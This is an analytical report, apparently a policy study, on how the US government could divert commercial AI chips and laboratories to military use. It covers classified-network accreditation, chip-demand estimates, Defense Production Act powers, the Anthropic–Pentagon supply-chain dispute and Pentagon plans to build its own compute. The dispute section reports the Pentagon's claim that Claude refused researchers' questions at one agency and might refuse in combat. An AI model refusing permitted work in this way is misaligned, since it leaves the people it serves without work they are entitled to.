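The Pentagon grades computing services by the data they may hold. Its Impact Levels 2 to 5 cover unclassified information. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DW reported that both levels go only as high as secret, but that would make Level 7 redundant. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on networks at both levels,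 without saying when the models would be available. The agreements cover the use of the companies' models on government networks and do not make the companies' own training clusters secure.

The closest precedent for converting a machine is Venado, a government supercomputer built with Nvidia chips at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory said it would move Venado to a secure, classified network. The move was under way in May, and by 28 August the laboratory had OpenAI's o3 model running on it. The process took about seven months, but conditions were unusually good. Venado was already at a nuclear weapons laboratory full of cleared staff, and the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) quotes an official saying the move had always been planned. A commercial cluster many times larger would probably take longer in peacetime,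 perhaps close to the 18 months that Stanley said the Pentagon can take to choose and approve new software for its networks.

In a war, officials could approve a site provisionally and accept the risk, but they would still need people to run it. Technicians replace failed parts every day in a cluster of this size, and engineers maintain the serving software, so both would need clearance or an escort. Clearing someone for top-secret work ordinarily takes months, and the United States rarely clears foreign citizens, who make up a large part of AI laboratories' staff. The government could borrow cleared technicians from cloud companies that already run classified data centres, but the number of such technicians is limited.

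Text is easy to send between a war zone and a training cluster, but video is hard. On its busiest day of the Iran war, the Pentagon used 20 billion tokens, or about 80 gigabytes of text. Spread over a day, that is 7 megabits a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. Ten thousand video feeds at 5 megabits a second each would need 50 gigabits a second. Fibre can carry that within the United States, but the satellite and radio links from a war zone may not be able to, and an enemy would try to jam them. Armed forces would often do better to run small image models near the cameras and send back only the detections.

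Those image models must also be adapted to military sensors. A radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, so a model trained mostly on ordinary photographs may misread it. Engineers correct this by training the model further on labelled military images. Many of those images are secret, so the training must also run on an accredited system, but it needs few chips because the models are small. Maven already has models adapted this way, and a new cluster could run copies of them.

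The times below are rough. The software figures are based on DeepSeek's daily switching and the V4 Pro tests, and the accreditation figure is based on Venado and on Stanley's estimate. The other figures are judgements.

| Step | Peacetime | Hurried wartime version |
|---|---|---|
| Save the run and stop it | Under an hour | Minutes |
| Load a model the laboratory already serves | Hours to days | Hours |
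| Make another company's model run well | Days on Nvidia chips, up to a month on others | About the same |
| Isolate and accredit the site | 7 to 18 months | 1 to 4 months |
| Find cleared staff | 3 to 12 months | Weeks, by borrowing them |
| Connect the theatre | Days for text, months for video | Weeks |
| Fit image models to new sensors | 1 to 6 months | Weeks |

Several of these steps can run at the same time, so accreditation mostly determines how long conversion takes. That weakens the case for converting a cluster in a short war. By the formula for payoff horizons, a seven-month conversion keeps 56% of its value in a war that leaders expect to last 12 months, which is less than a new model would keep if it were three months from completion and took 30 days to field.

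A government that cannot wait for a training cluster to be approved for classified work has two options. It could use the cluster for work that needs no secrets, such as searching widely used software for flaws, although a list of the programs searched might reveal the government's targets. Or it could move the chips to buildings that are already approved. That is simple for a few hundred chips but very hard for a hundred thousand, because few secure buildings have enough electricity. According to Shan and colleagues, an Nvidia B200 chip needs about 2.17 kilowatts including cooling and other overheads, so 100,000 of them would need 217 megawatts.

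### How many chips the military would need

DeepSeek reported that V3 and R1 read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in 24 hours, using an average of 1,814 chips. Atlas Cloud, a company that rents out AI chips, republished the account. Each chip therefore handled about 428 million tokens a day. At that rate, the Pentagon's 20 billion tokens in a day would have needed about 47 chips, which would have cost some $2,200 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have handled 44 times as many tokens.

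DeepSeek's rate looks high partly because 342 billion of the tokens it read came from a cache. When several requests begin with the same text, the server reuses its earlier work. Excluding cached tokens, each chip handled about 239 million a day, and at that rate the Pentagon would have needed 84 chips. Other engineers came close to DeepSeek's speed. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens read and 22,300 written per second for each machine of eight H100 chips, on a test system of 12 machines. If some machines only read and others only wrote, about 222 of them could do DeepSeek's day of work, compared with the 227 it used.

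Newer measurements cover a wide range:

- On single questions with quick replies, a B200 chip running V4 Pro handles 1,599 tokens a second when each user gets 50, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*. The Pentagon would have needed about 145 chips.
- Older chips do far worse at that reply speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens a second per chip, or about 3,100 chips for the Pentagon's day.
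- AI agents that write code do far better. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* gives 55,496 tokens a second per chip, so five chips would have been enough. SemiAnalysis explains that these agents reread their earlier work at every step, and the cache supplies most of it.

The table uses DeepSeek's own rate and the B200 rate. It also covers a model that takes 50 times as much compute to run and a war that uses 1,000 times as many tokens. The percentages are shares of a cluster of 200,000 chips of the same kind.

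| Demand | DeepSeek's 2025 rate | V4 Pro on B200 chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens a day | 47 chips (0.02%) | 145 chips (0.07%) |
| The same with a model 50 times costlier | 2,300 (1.2%) | 7,200 (3.6%) |
| 20 trillion tokens a day | 47,000 (23%) | 145,000 (72%) |
| 20 trillion with the costlier model | 2.3 million (12 clusters) | 7.2 million (36 clusters) |

Both multipliers are deliberately large. SemiAnalysis puts the chip rental for V4 Pro at about $0.30 per million tokens, so rental for a model 50 times costlier would be $15 per million. Twenty trillion tokens a day is more than two fifths of the traffic Google handles for outside companies. Serving that many tokens with such a model on B200 chips would take more computing capacity than all the world's AI chips had at the end of 2025. These figures assume an even load through the day. If commanders wanted three times the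 average in the busiest hour, they would need three times as many chips.

### Where training begins to suffer

By the delay formula, a laboratory that permanently loses a tenth of its research compute ends up about a month behind at fourfold yearly growth, a reasonable threshold for saying that diversion hurts. A tenth of a 200,000-chip B200 cluster running V4 Pro would handle about 2.8 trillion tokens a day, or 140 times the Pentagon's demand on its busiest day in the Iran war. With the more compute-intensive model, less than three times that day's demand would use up the same chips.

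A whole laboratory can handle more demand. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 equaled very roughly 700,000 B200s, and a tenth of those could handle about 9.6 trillion tokens a day, almost exactly the demand in the larger great-power estimate, with a million cyber agents running around the clock. The smaller estimate, with 100,000 agents, would need about 12,000 chips, less than 2% of the fleet.

Cyber work could push demand well past these levels because it benefits most from the best models, which need the most compute. If only the 100,000 agents used a model that needed 50 times as much compute as V4 Pro, they would require about 313,000 B200s, or 45% of a fleet like OpenAI's. If one laboratory supplied them all and spread the loss evenly, its research would eventually fall about five months behind. Caching would reduce demand. A million agents that each processed 1,000 tokens a second,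 most of them reread from a cache, would need only about 18,000 chips at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for coding agents. The military's demand for chips therefore depends at least as much on which model the agents run and how much of their reading is cached as on the number of agents.

Secrecy could make even a small military demand for chips harmful. Taking 145 chips out of a training run would hardly slow it, but accrediting them for classified work would be difficult in a building where uncleared researchers work. If the government isolated the whole building, the laboratory would lose every chip in it, and the disks would probably have to stay behind or be destroyed before the site returned to civilian use. For a war on the scale of the one in Iran, it would be far cheaper to buy 19 ordinary eight-chip servers and put them in a building that is already accredited.

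## What the law lets a government take from AI companies

A government that needs a few hundred chips can buy them like any other customer. Legal compulsion becomes useful when it wants many thousands and other customers have already booked them. In the United States, the main law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed early in the Korean War and has renewed dozens of times. The act gives the president power over companies' contracts but no longer lets him seize their property.

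### Priority orders and allocation orders

Two powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act matter for compute. The first lets the president require a company to fill a defence contract before any other, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls "queue-jumping". An AI laboratory that received such a priority order would give the government the same product as everyone else, but sooner. Officials use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers it well established.

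The second, much broader power lets the president make a company accept a contract it does not want. He can also issue allocation orders, which divide materials, services or facilities among users on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used these orders in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials have barely used them since.

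Under Commerce Department regulations, a contract can be rated DX or DO. DX is for a short list of the most urgent defence programmes. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. If two orders have the same rating, the one due first takes priority. Suppliers pass the rating down the chain, so if the Army bought servers under a rated contract, the server maker could put the rating on its own order to Nvidia and move ahead of laboratories waiting for the same chips. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a cloud provider, but its managers face up to a year in prison, which is a serious penalty.

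Allocation orders come in three kinds under the same regulations. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders. A directive requires it to take an action or stop one, for example by pausing a training run. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a given use. An allotment of chip-hours for training would be the closest modern parallel to the 1942 radio orders.

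The Defense Production Act covers materials, services and facilities. Cloud computing probably falls under all three, since chips are materials, a data centre is a facility and renting time on them is a service. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since withdrawn, relied on the Act to make developers report on their training runs. The order used only the information-gathering powers in Title VII, but Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

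Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution, but not for placing ordinary rated orders. An order to one cloud provider would probably not need them, whereas a scheme dividing all American AI chips between the armed forces and everyone else would.

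### The steel seizure and the Act's expiry date

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June that he had no such power, because neither Congress nor his position as commander-in-chief had given it to him. The Defense Production Act at the time allowed the government to requisition property, but the government told the Court that the Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, along with the Act's controls on prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

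A president therefore cannot use the Act to take over a training cluster as the government took over ships in 1942. He has to leave the owner in charge and issue orders about how the chips are used, which may achieve nearly the same result. An older mobilisation statute does let him take over a plant in wartime if its owner refuses a compulsory order, but Congress wrote it for factories that make arms and supplies, so a data centre may not qualify.

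Courts still ask whether Congress clearly granted the power a president claims. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs under the major questions doctrine, which makes courts sceptical when officials claim vast powers under vaguely worded laws. Rozenshtein concedes that the Act plainly authorises some compulsion, but he argues that a demand gets harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

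Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. On 2 September, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes the law's passage. H.R. 7688 would extend these provisions to September 2031. It passed its House committee 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

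H.R. 7688 would allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A major war would immediately meet the first condition, so the bill would restrain peacetime threats more than wartime diversion.

The Defense Production Act's compulsory powers have lapsed twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The first lapse covered the entire Gulf War, when the government used older mobilisation laws instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that some sections of the act never expire. One protects companies from lawsuits when they break other contracts to obey an order. Another allows competitors to make joint plans for national defence without breaking antitrust law, so AI laboratories could use it to pool compute even during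 a lapse.

Recent presidents have often used the Act to pay companies instead of commanding them. In October 2026 President Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production. An industry adviser told CBS News, in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, that the money would bring no short-term benefit because refineries had no spare capacity. AI chips pose the same problem in a short war. If every working chip is already in use, extra money mostly changes who gets it, and a government may get chips faster by ordering companies to supply them than by outbidding other users.

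### An order for a fifth of a provider's chips

A hypothetical cloud provider has 500,000 AI chips. One AI laboratory rents 300,000 on a long contract, other customers rent 150,000, and the provider uses 50,000 for its own products. The Pentagon places a rated order for 100,000 chips for six months, or about 438 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the order would cost between $660 million and $1.3 billion. The regulations forbid the provider to charge the government more than it charges others for comparable work, so it should receive roughly its normal income.

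The rating puts the Pentagon ahead of all other customers but does not rank the rest. Unless an allocation order specifies which customers must give up capacity, the provider chooses. It might protect its largest customer and cut off those on short contracts. A provider that also develops its own models, as Google does, might prefer to take chips from a rival lab.

The table shows how much research time the laboratory would lose under each choice by the end of the six months. The figures are based on the assumptions that the laboratory has no other provider, spends half its compute on research, and would otherwise have increased that compute fourfold a year, and that quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research.

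| Who gives up the 100,000 chips | Laboratory's loss | Delay if it spreads the loss evenly | Delay if research absorbs the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on short contracts | None | None | None |
| Everyone in proportion | 60,000 chips (20%) | 17 days | 36 days |
| The laboratory alone | 100,000 chips (33%) | 29 days | 70 days |

These delays would shrink by about half within a year of the chips' return. The same order could therefore delay frontier scaling by ten weeks or not at all, depending on choices that the law mostly leaves to two companies.

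Neither the provider nor the government would normally have to compensate the displaced customers. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded it about $25 million. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the manufacturer could be excused for putting military orders first even when officials had only asked informally. A claim against the government would probably fail too. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the year. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed nothing to a customer who had a contract for some of the plate, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. An AI laboratory that lost rented chips would presumably stop paying for them, but it would bear its losses from the delay and from any customers it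 turned away.

Even hurried approval of a site for secret data might take one to four of the six months. Until then, the Pentagon could use the chips only for unclassified work, though the displaced customers would already have lost them.

Laboratories that own their chips have more protection. Under the regulations, a company can normally refuse a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept orders up to the amount sold. SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic and Google, so it would have difficulty claiming that its compute is only for its own use. The Commerce Department can also override a refusal.

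### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the government came close to testing these powers on an AI laboratory in a dispute over contract terms, not chips. The Pentagon had originally accepted Anthropic's terms, which barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Then the January strategy memorandum that set the 30-day target for fielding new models also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

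Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He demanded that the company accept the new language by 27 February and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it did not. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion. The war with Iran began two days after the refusal.

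Rozenshtein argued the day after the meeting that the strength of the threat depended on what the government wanted. Priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sold it would have been legally simple, but the company was not refusing that.

Forcing Anthropic to sell Claude without the contractual limits is a harder case. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the model, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted access to nobody. The regulations let a company refuse a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power gave the government a slightly stronger case.

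The government would have had the most trouble forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove limits built into the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly require a company to make something it does not already supply. Some agencies believe it does, while Baker argues that Congress would have had to state such a requirement plainly. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would have a stronger case here. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model count as free speech.

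To divert compute in wartime, a government mostly needs to make only the simplest of these demands. A cyber command that wants 100,000 chips can order them from a cloud provider, which already rents out chips, and run a model whose developer sets no limits on its use. A lab's restrictions can keep its model out of a military operation, but they do not cover the chips the lab rents.

The threat could also work without a court ruling. Rozenshtein noted that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Musk's xAI had done so for classified work, which left Anthropic isolated. He also pointed out that Hegseth was contradicting himself by calling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain while threatening to use a law that presupposes its product is essential.

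The government then chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, one statute concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

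Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. She permanently blocked that designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The Pentagon argued that Claude might fail it during an operation. Its evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. The D.C. Circuit majority found this fear reasonable and held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent.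 It also held that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, so his decision did not punish speech.

Anthropic replied that Congress wrote the law to target saboteurs, that the Pentagon had less drastic options, and that Hegseth had not given the company the required notice. The court agreed that he had not followed the proper procedure but considered the error harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, adds that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude after delivery. The firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk. If so, the government could use that designation, instead of the Defense Production Act, to punish a provider that resisted a request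 for chips.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

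Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battle management and weapons development. It also reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure that no court has assessed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, says the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Because Anthropic has so many other customers, it can afford to refuse a military contract.

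If anything, the exclusion left Anthropic with slightly more compute for its own research and other customers. The appeals court's reasoning matters more for a future war. The majority excused the missing notice partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. A judge who followed this reasoning would probably let a wartime order for chips stand during the lawsuit, and a six-month order could expire before an appeal was decided.

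### Taking over a laboratory

The Defense Production Act does not allow the government to nationalise a laboratory, meaning to own or run it. Nationalisation would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. For Anthropic, that would be more than a trillion dollars at its November share price, roughly a thousand times the cost of renting 100,000 chips for six months.

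A common practical objection is that a laboratory's most valuable asset is its staff's knowledge, and staff could leave. Title I expressly excludes employment contracts from the president's priority power, so he could use that power to make the company perform a contract but not to keep a researcher at work. Staff have already used the threat of leaving as leverage. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week.

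Those employees had somewhere to go because Microsoft offered them jobs and had the chips they needed. In a war in which the government controlled most of the large clusters, researchers who resigned might find nowhere else to do the same work. A takeover may also change little for the people inside. In 1952 the commerce secretary told the steel companies' presidents to keep running their mills for the government. The workers stayed on the job during the seizure, except for a brief strike after a district judge ruled against it, and began a long strike after the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners. Researchers who object to a particular military use might still leave, even if their daily work changed little.

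Another reply is that more of a laboratory's knowledge is now in its code, records and models. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a successor team would inherit a capable assistant. But lines of code are a poor measure of the judgement needed to choose experiments, and a new team could waste months of compute repeating old mistakes.

The objection is strongest against a government that wants to build the next model. To run the current model for intelligence or cyber work, a government needs the model's weights, the chips and a fairly small number of engineers to keep the servers working, some of whom it could borrow from cloud companies. If the researchers resigned, military use would continue, but frontier scaling would slow further, on top of the delay from lost chips. Forced retraining would be hardest to obtain this way, because officials would depend on unwilling engineers to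 remove a model's restraints and might not be able to tell whether they had done it properly.

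## The defence contracts that already link AI laboratories to the military

Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI already sell their models to the Pentagon, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have agreed to run AI on its classified networks. In a war, officials could ask these suppliers for more before forcing them to provide it. How much time that would save depends on what the contracts supply, because a contract for chatbot accounts would help much less with diverting compute than one for a secure building full of chips.

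### From usage bans to classified networks

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In November Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Anthropic began offering Claude to the same agencies through Palantir, which already had a system approved for secret data on Amazon's cloud. In December OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril agreed to work together on defences against drones.

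In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts directly with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military work that it did not specify (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). If one company spent the whole $200 million on renting chips at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, it could rent between 7,600 and 15,200 of them for a year. That would be a small purchase for a laboratory, since Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but it is far more than the roughly 145 current Nvidia chips that the busiest day of the Iran war would have needed.

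In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The portal had a million users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.3 million after five. By then they had sent "tens of millions of prompts", or at most about 70 each, roughly one every two days. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per prompt, about 44 Nvidia B200 chips could have handled them. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of agents, which could have used much more compute, but it did not report how much work they did.

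Agreements for classified work followed in 2026. xAI reached one in late February, and OpenAI reached another a few days later, on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a young AI company. It added Oracle hours later, Breaking Defense reported.

On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. It had also planned to add Claude, but the contract dispute with Anthropic prevented this, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

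### What each agreement supplies

The agreements differ in what they would contribute to a wartime conversion:

| Agreement | Models | Company engineers | Approved hosting | Reserved chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four contracts, July 2025 | Agents for unspecified missions | Help to develop the agents | Not described | None published |
| GenAI.mil, December 2025 onwards | Gemini, then Grok and ChatGPT | Not described | Sensitive but unclassified data (Level 5) | None published |
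| OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI's models, through the cloud only | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Classified cloud | None published |
| Eight companies, May 2026 | Unspecified "capabilities" | Not described | Secret and above (Levels 6 and 7) | None published |

OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it quotes parts of its contract and promises "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the customer. Having engineers with security clearances in place before a war could save months. Their number is unknown, and their contracted task is to help the government use finished models. Moving a few dozen of them would probably not slow OpenAI's research, though they might later show officials how to run a much larger system.

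No published agreement gives the military first claim on a company's chips or sets aside a number of them. The parts of its contract that OpenAI quotes concern surveillance, weapons and human control. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the official announcement of the May deals, says the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities". Those resources could be servers, staff or money, and the department gave no quantities. Noury, a Military Times reporter, wrote that the Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms.

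The unpublished text might still reserve computing capacity for the Pentagon, which would be an ordinary provision for a large cloud customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth on 6 July that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use", and asked him for the full language of all eight agreements by 20 July (Warren 2026). A reservation would save the Pentagon some time, but the Pentagon could get much the same result without one by sending the provider a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

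### What would still take time

A service can take months to launch after a contract is signed. Work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it opened on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The launch took nearly seven months even though OpenAI already served the model to the public, the portal already existed, and the service was for unclassified work such as planning documents and administration. Los Alamos needed about as long to move its Venado supercomputer to a secret network. Some of the time spent on the ChatGPT launch may have gone on features or paperwork instead of security, and officials would hurry in a war.

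When OpenAI signed its classified agreement in February, its models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* (2026). Warren noted that Reflection had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon chose it for a classified agreement.

OpenAI's terms also exclude some of the uses that would need the most compute. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under the February agreement, and OpenAI says that serving them would require a new agreement. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and intercepts communications. If it wanted to run cyber agents on OpenAI's models, it would have to negotiate first, perhaps during the war. It could avoid the delay by using another company's model, or one that anyone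 can download.

OpenAI can also end the contract if the government breaks its terms, and it decides which automatic checks screen the military's requests. These powers apply to its models but do not extend to the chips it rents.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that bears on several of these gaps. He addressed it to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments with security duties. The text, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders officials to do the following:

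- By 3 September, draw up a plan to give every national security agency enough computing, including new AI data centres built to high security standards, if Congress pays for them.
- By 3 October, change purchasing rules so that the newest models from several suppliers reach officials quickly.
- By the same date, start partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft. The government could help them vet staff and strengthen the security of their data centres.
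- Also by 3 October, begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help when needed.

The security partnerships may matter most for converting private clusters to military use. They are meant to keep foreign spies from stealing models, but they also help provide vetted technicians and guarded buildings, which are much of what a commercial site must add before it can hold secret data. A laboratory that accepted this help in peacetime would have a head start on accreditation, which is probably the slowest step in a conversion.

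Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. Read broadly, the order would prevent a laboratory short of chips from slowing its military service to serve other customers. No other published policy comes as close to giving the military first claim on chips, but the order protects only systems already in use and gives the Pentagon no right to additional capacity. It is also in tension with OpenAI's February contract, which left the company in full control of its safety checks, including updates to them.

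The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "operational imperatives". The Pentagon might therefore go back to a company it had excluded, such as Anthropic, if a war made the company's model valuable enough.

The published text does not authorize officials to take or reserve private chips. A classified annex was due within 90 days, and it might cover wartime arrangements that the public version omits.

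### The Pentagon's plan to own its supercomputers

The Pentagon plans to address its shortage of secure computing mainly by buying its own. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $46.0 billion for what it calls sovereign AI infrastructure (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). Of this, $29.5 billion is for equipment under the AI Arsenal programme. The other $16.5 billion would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, with $12.3 billion for operations and $4.2 billion for equipment.

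According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the programme would build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with AI supercomputers at the same time. The buildings would meet the standards for the most sensitive intelligence from the start, avoiding the months needed to convert a commercial site. The budget document describes a central facility for training models, regional centres beside military commands at home and overseas, and computing in containers that units could move. Officials wrote that their current practice of buying separate clusters as needed was inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable". The request also covers some capacity that contractors would own and operate, so the Pentagon would still depend on private data centres.

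At the price Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, $29.5 billion would rent 325,000 chips for nearly two years. The number it would buy is harder to estimate. Suppose each B200 costs $100,000 installed, including its share of the servers, the network and a secure building. The money would then buy about 295,000 chips, roughly 2,000 times what the busiest day of the Iran war needed. The table compares that fleet with the earlier estimates for a war with a great power:

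| Wartime demand | B200 chips needed | Share of a 295,000-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work, video and 100,000 cyber agents | 12,000 | 4% |
| Staff work, video and a million cyber agents | About 70,000 | 24% |
| 100,000 cyber agents on a model 50 times costlier to run | 313,000 | 106% |

If the programme were finished before a war, the Pentagon could meet the first two demands without drawing on the laboratories, and come close to meeting the third. The main uncertainty is when it would be finished. All $46 billion is in a part of the request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, and Congress had not yet approved it when DefenseScoop reported on it in May. Construction would come after approval, so the Pentagon would probably have few of these chips in a war that began in 2027.

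Buying the chips would also reduce the supply available to the laboratories. A fleet of 295,000 B200s is equivalent to about 740,000 H100s, or 5 to 6% of all the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The effect would hardly be noticeable if the orders were spread over several years of peacetime. But if war broke out while the orders were unfilled, the Pentagon could use priority ratings to divert chips from the laboratories without seizing a cluster.

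### Channel or substitute

Officials could use the existing contracts to convert private AI to war work, or the contracts could supply so much in peacetime that conversion becomes unnecessary. The second is much more likely for a war on the scale of the one in Iran. The four laboratories' 2025 contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million. Without Anthropic's share, the remaining $600 million would rent 23,000 to 46,000 chips for a year, at least 150 times what the war's busiest day needed. Even after the companies' spending on engineers, there would be enough money for chips.

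The shortage of secure space is a more serious limit. When James Mazol complained in September that the Pentagon lacked secure compute, it already had agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. Until government data centres open, the armed forces can expand classified work fastest in cloud buildings that already have approval. Those buildings are few and have limited electricity, so a sudden demand for tens of thousands of chips could force the Pentagon to convert commercial sites after all.

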